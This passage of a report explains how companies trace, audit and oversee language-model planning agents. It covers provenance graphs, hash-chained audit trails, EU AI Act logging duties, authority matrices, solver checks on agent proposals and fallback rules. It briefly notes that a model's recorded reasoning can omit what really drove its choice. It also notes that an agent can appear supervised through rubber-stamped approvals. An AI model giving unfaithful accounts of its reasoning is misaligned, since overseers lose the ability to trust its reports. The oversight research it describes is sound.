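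The director would still have to judge whether that was good enough. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a definition of traceability that covers how far each part of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", but argues that nothing in a traced record determines whether a part has done so. The heater record could link the approval to the forecast perfectly without showing whether the planner should have checked the date on the sales file.

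### Following the 40 back to its source

Provenance describes where a piece of data came from, what happened to it and who was responsible. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a standard vocabulary for provenance called PROV. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file or a plan. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a forecasting run. An agent bears responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term has a broader meaning in PROV than it does among people who build AI agents.

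A provenance graph joins these with a small set of relations. For the heaters, it could contain the following statements:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 40 heaters | was generated by | Tuesday's approval |
| Tuesday's approval | was associated with | The planner |
| Tuesday's approval | used | The proposal |
| The proposal | was generated by | The call to the language model |
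| The call to the language model | used | The prompt |
| The prompt | was derived from | Monday's forecast |
| The prompt | was derived from | Last week's plan |
| Monday's forecast | was generated by | The forecasting run |
| The forecasting run | used | A sales file ending on 3 May |
| The sales file | was attributed to | The data team |

Each relation points from a result to something earlier, so an investigator can work backwards from the order to the approval, the proposal, the call to the model, the prompt, the forecast, the forecasting run and finally the sales file. On 10 May, a garden centre next to store 14 began selling cheaper heaters. The file stopped a week too early to show the drop in sales, and the forecast stayed at 40.

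The investigator can also follow the graph forwards from the file to the other plans that used it. If there are 12, the chain can correct them before more stock goes to the wrong shops.

PROV has no special terms for prompts or language models, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and each tool run as an activity. A tool run can be "informed by" one or more calls to a model. Each call uses a prompt and a model, which is recorded with its name, provider and temperature. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent.

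Souza and colleagues designed a system to record how a language model chooses settings for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer, and the language model chooses among them. The language model's earlier choices are part of the input for later ones, so one mistake can spread through the whole component. A planning tool that puts last week's plan into this week's prompt can spread mistakes in the same way.

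Souza and colleagues showed that their software could answer five kinds of question, including where faulty data came from and which later steps a decision affected. The preliminary test used a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished. They did not report how much the recording slowed the work, or whether engineers found faults faster with it. Someone also has to notice that a decision is wrong before tracing its cause.

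One of the five questions asks for the reasoning behind a decision, and the software answers it by retrieving the language model's response. As the planted-hint tests showed, that text may leave out what led to the choice.

Attributing a response to an AI agent doesn't make the software answerable to the director either. *From Traceability to Justifiability* cites a design principle from the US standards institute NIST, under which an organisation can trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". PROV's "acted on behalf of" relation can record this link, and the heater graph should use it to connect the tool to the planner or her department.

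### Sequence and cause

The heater graph can't show which source the model relied on, and more detail would not fix this. The prompt contained Monday's forecast and last week's plan, both with a figure of 40, and the graph links the prompt to both. If the model copied last week's plan, the tool would recommend 40 again next week even if the data team corrected the sales file.

Ojewale and colleagues accept that their audit trails can show the order of events but not that one caused another. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) discusses another approach, from computer science, which expresses accountability through structural causal models. These models specify how each quantity depends on others, so people can work out what would have happened if one had been different. A solver's constraints and objective provide much of this information, but people have to run experiments to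 get it for a language model.

A good record lets an investigator test what led the model to its recommendation. She could take the saved prompt, change the forecast to 25, leave last week's plan in place and run it 100 times. If the model still recommended 40 in most runs, last week's plan would be the more likely source of that number. Without the exact prompt, including the hidden instructions, she would be testing a different request.

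### Records of the system as well as the plan

Some causes of a recommendation come before the sales file, such as people's decisions to make the tool maximise profit, use a particular supplier and add last week's plan to every prompt. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that traceability has to cover how and why people created a system, as well as how it worked. Kroll examined how policy documents from around the world describe traceability, derived software requirements from them, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools available to meet them.

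Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability", which means keeping the records needed to assess a whole decision process. They take the idea from English administrative law, which courts use to review the decisions of public bodies. The courts mostly examine how a decision was made, not whether it was right. For example, they ask whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and whether she improperly left the whole decision to someone else.

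A reviewer can check much of this record without understanding the model. The saved prompt can show that the model received last week's plan, which may well be irrelevant to this week's demand. Log times showing that the planner approved 300 lines in two minutes suggest that she left the decision to the software.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and each stage into steps such as procurement, testing and audit. At each step, an organisation should ask who may have to give an account and to whom, and then keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to that audience. They also insist on recording what actually happens, because practice often differs from the written procedure. For example, a manual may tell planners to check the date of every forecast, but it doesn't show whether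 a particular planner did so.

The legal comparison doesn't fit a business perfectly, because a director cares whether the plan made money, and a planner can follow every step and still send heaters to the wrong shop. Cobbe and colleagues offer a method for deciding what to record, but they haven't tested it in an organisation. They don't argue that companies should meet public-sector standards.

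Ojewale and colleagues turned similar ideas into a small software library. Their audit trail records technical events, such as a new model version going live, and human decisions, such as an approval or the waiver of a normal check, in one dated sequence. The entry for each decision includes its owner, reason, scope and any conditions. In an invented example, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators can see from the trail which model version, prompt template and settings were live at the time and who approved them, but they still have to interview staff to learn why the customer received that advice.

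The approvals in this design mostly cover datasets, model versions and the release of a system to more users. A shop chain could use the same format to approve individual plans, but it would need thousands of entries instead of a few dozen.

The design also allows for suppliers that won't share their records. A supplier can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own trail, with a few harmless details such as the model's version number. The shop chain could then confirm that the supplier changed the model in the spring without seeing how.

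Ojewale and colleagues conclude that the overhead is modest because the library needs few changes to existing code. They don't report measuring running time, storage or staff hours, or testing whether investigators reach better conclusions with a trail. They call for field experiments on whether a trail changes people's behaviour. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), researchers have described what people should be able to trace in algorithmic systems, but haven't mapped where tracing fails in a large platform's recommender system.

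### Detecting changes to the record

After the loss on the heaters, someone in the data team could change the recorded forecast from 40 to 25, so that the planner appeared to have ignored it. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in a chain each code is calculated from the new entry and the previous code.

A toy version computes each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits. Starting from 11, the forecast of 40 gives 7 × 11 + 40 = 117, so its code is 17. The proposal of 40 gives 7 × 17 + 40 = 159, so its code is 59, and the approval of 40 gives 7 × 59 + 40 = 453, so its code is 53.

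If someone changes the forecast to 25, its code should be 02, but the record contains 17. If they replace the 17 with 02, the next code should be 54, but the record contains 59. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later code.

The toy rule is easy to cheat because a forecast of 140 would also give 17. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same code.

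Someone who controls the whole file can still change the forecast and recalculate everything after it. In the toy example, the last code would then be 18 instead of 53, and only someone who had kept a copy of the 53 would notice. To make such changes detectable, the system could send its latest code to an outside auditor every night. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection, but their prototype only checks the chain by recalculating it. That check would miss a complete rewrite or the removal of the last few entries, because the codes would still match in both cases.

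When a model is in use, the prototype stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, partly to protect privacy. An investigator who has a copy of the prompt can use the hash to confirm that the model received exactly that text. If nobody kept a copy, the hash can't recover the text. Hashes also can't show that an entry was true when someone made it.

### Running the request again

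An investigator might try to verify the record by sending the saved prompt to the model again. A single repeat could give a different figure even if every entry in the record were correct, because the software samples each answer. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully prevent this.

Rerunning the model from the record many times is more informative than rerunning it once. If the original output recommended 40 and 58 of 100 reruns do too, that output was typical. If none of them does, the record probably has the wrong prompt, settings or model version, or leaves something out.

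Repeating the request stops working once the supplier withdraws the model. Companies that host models retire old versions, and the replacement might recommend 35 from the same prompt, but that wouldn't establish what the old model did in May. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

Given the saved data and constraints, any sound solver should find the same maximum profit of £1,060, although solvers may return different plans when several are equally good. But the company has to save anything a language model writes, because it may never be able to reproduce it.

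### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some records compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must supply instructions that describe its capabilities and limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The provider and the organisations that use the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

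The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people need to be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most kinds of listed high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to explain what happened inside the model. The right belongs to the person affected, such as a warehouse worker, and not to the manager who used the system.

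These duties cover less than the heater record does. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require managers to record why they accepted a recommendation. Six months is also short, so a worker who challenges a decision after eight months could find that the logs no longer exist.

Most planning tools are not on the high-risk list. The table shows where some of them probably stand:

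| Planning tool | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Sends stock to shops | Not high-risk |
| Plans routes from addresses and van sizes | Not high-risk |
| Fills shifts by availability and licences | Unclear, probably not high-risk |
| Assigns tasks by workers' behaviour or personal traits | High-risk |
| Sets priorities for sending ambulances or fire engines | High-risk |
| Acts as a safety component in running road traffic or the electricity, gas or water supply | High-risk |
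| Plans exclusively military operations | Outside the Act |

A small change can move a tool from one row to another. A route planner that only orders the stops is not high-risk, but it probably becomes high-risk if it gives the hardest routes to the drivers who have been fastest. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which may help with cases such as the frozen-food depot's roster.

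The military exclusion depends on how people use the system, not on who built it. An army's targeting software is outside the Act, but the same software would lose the exclusion if a civilian rescue service adopted it. It would then be high-risk only if its new use were on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards.

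Data Protection Report adds that providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not a system is high-risk. A chain with shops in the EU would therefore have to take steps to help its planners understand the heater tool, but the Act's high-risk rules would not require it to keep a record of the plan.

### Standards for logging and management

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a model for organising the information. ISO listed it as in the final steps before publication. It is meant for use with a risk management system, so an organisation has to work out which events matter for its own risks.

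A European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to the ISO/IEC standard and is closer to the AI Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers which events a deployer needs to monitor and what the instructions for use should contain, and it separates changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. The outdated sales file would be a change inside the system. The draft is meant to become a harmonised EU standard, and providers that follow it could then presume that they meet the corresponding parts of the Act.

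ISO/IEC 42001 is broader. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation governs its use of AI. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025) notes that organisations of any size or sector can apply it. The shop chain could adopt it even though no law requires this for heaters. The director could learn from a certificate that the company has such processes, but not whether Tuesday's record is any good.

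### Records that watch the staff

A director who has a record of every edit planners make to a tool's recommendations can rank them by how often they overrule it. Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about such records. Forty-seven per cent said that their organisation used them to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 per cent said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

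Fifty-eight of the 100 participants said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. The sample came from an online recruitment platform and most participants had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are a rough guide. The questions also covered algorithmic systems in general, not just generative AI.

For a planning tool, the main danger is probably that people stop using their judgement. At Zalando, some of the managers' overrides raised profits. A planner who expects to lose her bonus for overriding too often has a reason to accept the tool's recommendation of 40 heaters, even when she has seen the new garden centre.

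Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata (such as times and version numbers) to full text. They also recommend logging who opens the records. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of records for worker surveillance. Metadata alone would leave the record incomplete, because times and version numbers can't show why the planner cut store 22 to ten heaters. The chain might do better to keep her reasons but control who reads them. For example, it could let the director open the record of a plan that lost money but forbid searching every planner's edits for signs of disobedience.

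### Records that nobody reads

If the chain plans 50 products for 200 shops each week, it produces 10,000 recommendations a week. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can make a process harder to understand, because reviewers can't find what matters. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74 per cent said that their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, so these organisations presumably read some of them. Only 11 per cent had received a question or challenge from outside about their records.

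The director could read a random sample of the records, which would probably reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If 2 per cent of the recommendations were based on outdated data, a sample of 100 records would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 were, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

Software can check every record for faults that people have anticipated. Ojewale and colleagues call for tools that filter large trails and flag anomalies or breaches of policy. In the heater case, software that compared the last date in the sales file with the date of the forecast could have warned the planner on Tuesday morning, before she approved the plan. This check would not have revealed the garden centre, which she could have learned about by ringing the shop.

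## Designs for dividing authority between managers and systems

A record can show that a planner approved an order, but someone must first decide which orders need approval. Suppose a pet shop chain uses a language-model agent that makes 400 restocking recommendations a day, from a box of birdseed to a lorryload of dog food. The replenishment manager can't read them all, but she doesn't want the agent to buy a year's supply of cat litter without her knowledge. She has to decide which orders the agent may place alone, which need a person's approval, and who should give it.

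Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, offer a detailed framework for such decisions. They argue that the more a system may do by itself, the more explicit rules it needs, which they call the autonomy paradox. Banks likewise have more rules for traders than for cashiers. The paper, which a journal accepted in May 2026, describes what an organisation should build but reports no trial of the whole design.

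### What the agent may do alone

The framework describes a system's autonomy along six dimensions. The paper names them without much explanation, but they translate fairly easily into questions about the pet shops:

| Dimension | Question about the agent | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action scope | What kinds of action can it take? | It can order from existing suppliers but not change prices |
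| Commitment authority | What can it commit the company to without approval? | Orders under £1,000 |
| Action latency | How soon does an action take effect? | Orders leave at 4 p.m. |
| Override structure | Who can stop an action, and until when? | Any planner, until 4 p.m. |
| Temporal state coupling | How much does today's action affect later ones? | Dog food fills the warehouse for three weeks |
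| Guardrail tightness | How strict are the limits? | No order above twice the usual quantity |

Dai and colleagues single out commitment authority and override structure because together they divide decision rights between people and the system. An agent that can spend £1,000 per order has much more power if its orders go out immediately than if a planner has until 4 p.m. to cancel them. A per-order limit also doesn't cap total spending. An agent that places 360 orders of £900 in a day spends £324,000 without breaking the rule, so the chain needs a daily budget as well.

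The rules for what an agent may decide may not describe what happens in practice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, the decisions an agent is permitted to make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them. The paper proposes measuring autonomy by recording, for each task, whether a person delegated it, the agent consulted someone, or they worked on it together. For example, a manager might learn that the agent consults someone on half of the small orders it could place alone. But asking for approval counts as consultation, so the agent could look well supervised even if a planner approved every request within two seconds.

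An agent can also have authority before there is an order to approve, and a spending limit would not affect that authority. If the agent decides that a jump in sales of rabbit hutches is a data error, no planner will see a recommendation to buy more. Trumpler and colleagues therefore treat interpreting information as a separate stage of delegation, where people should check the agent's interpretations.

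### Checking a proposal before it becomes an order

In what Dai and colleagues call "propose-then-certify", a model proposes an action and optimisation software checks it against hard constraints and risk limits. If the proposal fails, the software can replace it with a nearby plan that passes or fall back on a more cautious rule.

Suppose the agent proposes sending 200 sacks of dog food to Leeds and 130 to York on a lorry that holds 300. The closest plan that fits, measured by the sum of the squared changes, cuts each delivery by 15 sacks, to 185 and 115. But if York earns more on each sack, it would be better to take all 30 from Leeds. A program that only makes the smallest correction can't work this out, but a solver given the profits can find the better plan.

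The framework requires a log entry for every such repair and treats repeated repairs as a warning. If the software shrinks 30 lorryloads in one day, the lorry's capacity may have dropped out of the agent's prompt. Writing "never exceed 300 sacks" in the prompt would not replace the check, because a prompt can't enforce a limit. Dai and colleagues also consider a second AI model a weak check on the first, since the two often share data and blind spots.

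Certification covers only the constraints that somebody has written. The corrected plan fits on the lorry even if Leeds sells 20 sacks a week and needs nine weeks to sell its delivery. The chain could forbid any order that exceeds four weeks' sales, but this would also block sensible orders before Christmas, so someone would have to approve the exceptions.

### A factory, a warehouse and a fallback rule

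Dai and colleagues illustrate the full design with a plant that supplies a distribution centre. Each period, the system decides how much to produce and how much to ship. Two equations keep track of the stock:

plant stock next period = plant stock + production − shipments

centre stock − backlog next period = centre stock − backlog + arrivals − demand

The backlog is the number of units that customers have ordered but not received. The paper gives only symbols, so suppose the plant starts with 50 bags of dog food, produces 80 and ships 90, which leaves 40. The centre starts with 30 bags and no backlog, and receives 60 from an earlier shipment. Customers order 110, so the centre runs out and has a backlog of 20. If production costs £10 a bag, storage at the plant £1 and each backlogged bag £15, the period costs 800 + 40 + 300 = £1,140.

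Future demand, delivery times and plant capacity are unknown, so the design uses a generative model to produce possible futures. Preferably, the model makes a single random draw and then transforms it by fixed equations, so that an auditor who has the draw can reproduce the same future exactly. Dai and colleagues don't claim that such models perform better than others, and they acknowledge that a repeatable calculation can still rest on a wrong assumption.

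The system then chooses the replenishment policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst plausible set of probabilities. Suppose a lean policy costs an average of £1,000 a week under the usual forecast and £2,500 if delivery delays become common, while a cautious policy costs £1,100 and £1,400 respectively. The lean policy is less expensive under the usual forecast, but the system would choose the cautious one because its worst average is lower. Someone still has to decide how bad the plausible delays can be, and a manager who assumes very severe delays could justify holding far too much stock. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ordinary and worst-case results together.

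Once the policy is running, the system monitors signals such as falling service, longer delivery times and repeated orders at the limit of capacity. It also compares the variance of orders to the plant with the variance of customer demand. If demand over four weeks is 90, 110, 90 and 110 bags, and orders are 80, 120, 80 and 120, the variance is 100 for demand and 400 for orders. The ratio of four suggests that the system is overreacting to changes in demand.

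When a signal crosses its threshold, the system switches to a base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed target. With a target of 200 bags, 60 in stock, 90 on the way and a backlog of 20, it orders 200 − (60 + 90 − 20) = 70 bags. A planner can check this calculation on paper, which makes the rule a good fallback when nobody knows why the agent's orders have become erratic. If the problem persists, a person must approve orders before they become binding.

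The paper doesn't specify the thresholds or how long a "persistent" breach lasts. The pet shops might switch to the base-stock rule when the ratio exceeds two, and require a person's authorisation once it has stayed above two for three weeks. The framework requires a clearly assigned owner for each escalation and a log of the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason. Without an owner, the warning may go to a shared mailbox and remain unread because each person assumes someone else is checking it.

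### An authority matrix for 400 orders a day

The inventory example refers to an authority matrix, a table of who may approve what, but the paper doesn't fill one in. The pet shops' version might look like this:

| Recommendation | Number a day | What the agent may do | Who answers for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 with no warning | 360 | Place the order, which planners can cancel until 4 p.m. | The replenishment manager, who set the limit |
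| £1,000 to £10,000, or one the solver had to correct | 36 | Propose it | The planner who approves it |
| Over £10,000, or from a new supplier | 4 | Propose it | The purchasing director |
| Any order during a persistent warning | Up to 400 | Calculate the base-stock quantity | The operations director |

The replenishment manager is accountable for 360 orders she may never see. Although she can't explain each order, she can say why she set the limit at £1,000 and show how often small orders have gone wrong.

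The last row could cause trouble if a warning covers every product. At six minutes each, 400 reviews would take 40 hours, which is a full working day for five people. The operations director would probably approve the orders in bulk, just when the orders most need attention. Limiting the warning to the affected products would be better. If it covers only 30 orders for cat litter, the reviews take three hours.

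On an ordinary day, the manager has to decide how many orders to refer to a person. Referring 5 per cent takes two hours, and referring 25 per cent takes ten. Suppose that eight of the 400 recommendations contain a serious mistake, and that software ranks orders by how unusual they look. The numbers of mistakes below are invented, but a useful ranking would produce a similar pattern:

| Share referred | Reviews | Reviewers' time | Mistakes they see | Mistakes nobody sees |
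|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 hours | 6 | 2 |
| 25% | 100 | 10 hours | 7 | 1 |
| 100% | 400 | 40 hours | 8 | 0 |

If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, a missed mistake costs £100, and reviewers catch every mistake in the orders they check, referring 10 per cent of orders is cheapest. The reviews cost £120 and the missed mistakes £200, or £320 in total, compared with £460 at 5 per cent and £400 at 25 per cent. If a missed mistake costs £500, referring 25 per cent becomes cheapest, at £800. The chain might therefore refer a larger share of orders for refrigerated medicines than for rubber balls.

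How the software ranks orders for review matters as much as the share it refers. If it picked orders at random, referring 25 per cent would catch only two of the eight mistakes on average. Reviewers also miss some mistakes. If they notice half of those in the orders they review, the 10 per cent rule leaves five mistakes a day instead of two. Dai and colleagues add false alarms and delays to the trade-off, since an order for fish food that waits for review may arrive too late.

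### Agents that run a simulated supply chain

Some of the best evidence on giving language-model agents authority to order stock comes from the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order or produce every week. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take time. Players tend to overreact, so a small rise in sales leads to larger and larger orders further up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

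In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language-model agent and compared the results with those of more than 100 undergraduates. The best arrangement cut total costs by as much as 67 per cent, while some older models incurred costs up to five times as high as the students'. Costs also varied between identical runs by 13 to 46 per cent of the average, depending on the model.

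Part of the improvement came from limiting the agents' authority. Capping each agent's orders at a fixed budget cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Showing the agents current customer demand also helped, but the more capable models did worse when they also received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of it. Managers may therefore make an agent's orders worse by giving it every report they would want themselves.

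A follow-up by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, raised the best saving to 80 per cent, using a small model called Qwen-3 4B. It also looked more closely at the bad runs. Each set of agents played the same 25-week game 30 times:

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
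| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues found that orders varied more between runs at the factory than at the retailer, and more in later weeks. They call this "agent bullwhip". It occurred even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents caused the variation. Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 samples didn't help. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor ordering policy rather than to random slips. A manager therefore can't make an agent reliable by asking it the same question several times.

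Extra training on simulated supply chains worked much better, as the last row shows. Training and testing used different patterns of demand but the same four-stage game, so it's unclear how well the trained agents would cope with problems in a real warehouse, such as damaged stock or bankrupt suppliers.

The students are also a weak benchmark, because people are notoriously bad at the Beer Game. Long and colleagues observed that the newer models often used an order-up-to policy, which is the same idea as the base-stock rule. A spreadsheet can apply that rule without varying between runs. Before giving an agent more authority, a company should compare it with its existing stock rule.

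The right amount of authority may also depend on an agent's position in the supply chain. In their Beer Game simulation, Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between autonomy and cost, but more autonomy helped agents nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer.

### Other proposals for dividing the work

Researchers at Constructor University in Germany have proposed a framework for choosing suppliers. According to idw's *Accountable AI* (2026), a language model interprets the purchasing request, organises the evidence from suppliers and explains the result. The analysis follows explicit rules, and people intervene at key stages and remain accountable for the assumptions, the evidence and the final decision.

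This design gives the language model less authority than propose-then-certify does, because the rules and the people determine what the company does. But the model still prepares the evidence, and if it reads a safety certificate's expiry date as 2027 when the document says 2025, the rules may rank the wrong supplier first even when applied correctly. To catch this, a person would have to compare the extracted date with the certificate, so "evidence" is probably the most demanding of the items people answer for.

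The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University offers advice to military commanders who use AI to support their decisions. It asks whether a system has a clearly defined scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well people and the system work as a team. It says commanders should decide when, where and in what context staff may use the system, and adjust its settings as conditions change.

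*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives similar advice and adds that deployment should be reversible. It compares permission to deploy a system to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or relax as circumstances change. It also recommends that operators train on the system, that those involved in lethal decisions take examinations, and that each unit regularly prove it can use the system properly. A safety officer should record failures and pass on new information.

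An authority matrix lists who may approve an order, but Probasco and colleagues also ask whether that person is competent to approve it. The pet shops could apply this idea with little effort by letting planners approve large orders only after they have found the mistakes in a set of past orders. The case for these measures rests on argument and existing military practice, not on a comparison of units with and without them.

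Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, takes a stricter position. Dai and colleagues quote her view that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". They also cite her argument for keeping it out of weapon control until its hallucinations can be modelled and predicted. Her position would affect software that dispatches ambulances or controls a power grid, but not the pet shops, where a stock shortage is unlikely to endanger anyone.

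Dai and colleagues share her concern about unpredictable models, but would let AI recommend actions for a power grid if security constraints filter them first. The disagreement is about whether the filter covers the dangerous mistakes. Grid engineers have a strong test because they have long specified which failures a network must survive. Rules for ambulances might require one within eight minutes of every district but not account for a bridge that closed that morning. A solver could make the same mistake, but its plan would at least be the best for a stated objective. A language model might pick any plan the rules allow, including a bad one that nobody thought to forbid.

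Most of these designs have only been argued for or simulated. *A Hybrid AI Framework for Automating High-Stakes Procurement Workflows* describes an apparent exception, a system in use for purchases by marketing and administrative departments. Language models extract data from attachments, check the data against business rules and write reasons for the outcome. The system combines fixed pass-or-fail checks with the models' stated confidence. The deployment shows that a company was willing to use the design, but not that the design helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

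### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose the pet-shop manager refers 25 per cent of orders but gives the reviewer only two hours. The reviewer then has 72 seconds for each order instead of six minutes, and will probably approve nearly all of them. A person still approves every large order, as the matrix requires. David Vallejo, an executive at the software company SAP, told TechTarget that people's involvement in major supply-chain decisions is more about approval than hands-on intervention.

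Pressure for speed can also weaken a careful process. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports about Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel's military used to identify targets. According to those reports, people oversaw the recommendations extensively before October 2023 but no longer reviewed each one afterwards.

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and allow enough time for each. Vallejo says that companies can already let systems make many lower-impact decisions without people. He has an interest in saying so because his employer, SAP, sells supply-chain software, but the arithmetic supports his point. A planner with four hours can review 40 orders properly, at six minutes each, but would have only 36 seconds each for 400.

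She could also write down her own quantity before seeing the agent's. If this takes two minutes each time, it adds 80 minutes to a day with 40 reviews, so the chain might reserve it for the largest orders. In the experiment with photographs of meals, this kind of step reduced reliance on wrong advice but also seemed to make people reject more good advice.

Another proposal is to mix in test cases with known errors, much as airport security projects images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. The pet shops could add two false orders a day and make sure that none reaches a supplier. If the planner catches six of the ten in a week, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, so the manager should wait a couple of months before judging her. The false orders also have to resemble real mistakes, because an obvious error, such as a request for 9,000 hamster wheels,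 would test only whether she is paying attention. Researchers often plant errors in experiments, but evidence from working planning departments is hard to find.

Companies have more experience monitoring how often people reject recommendations. Zara and Zalando both recorded managers' changes to proposed prices, although researchers used the data to study overrides rather than to find people who approved without reading. A low rejection rate may mean that the planner is careless or that the agent is good. Planting errors among the orders helps to distinguish the two. If a planner rejects 1 per cent of real orders but catches nine out of ten planted errors, the agent is probably doing well. If she catches only one in ten, her approvals are weak evidence that the orders are sound. The manager should avoid setting a target for rejections, because planners could meet it by rejecting good orders.
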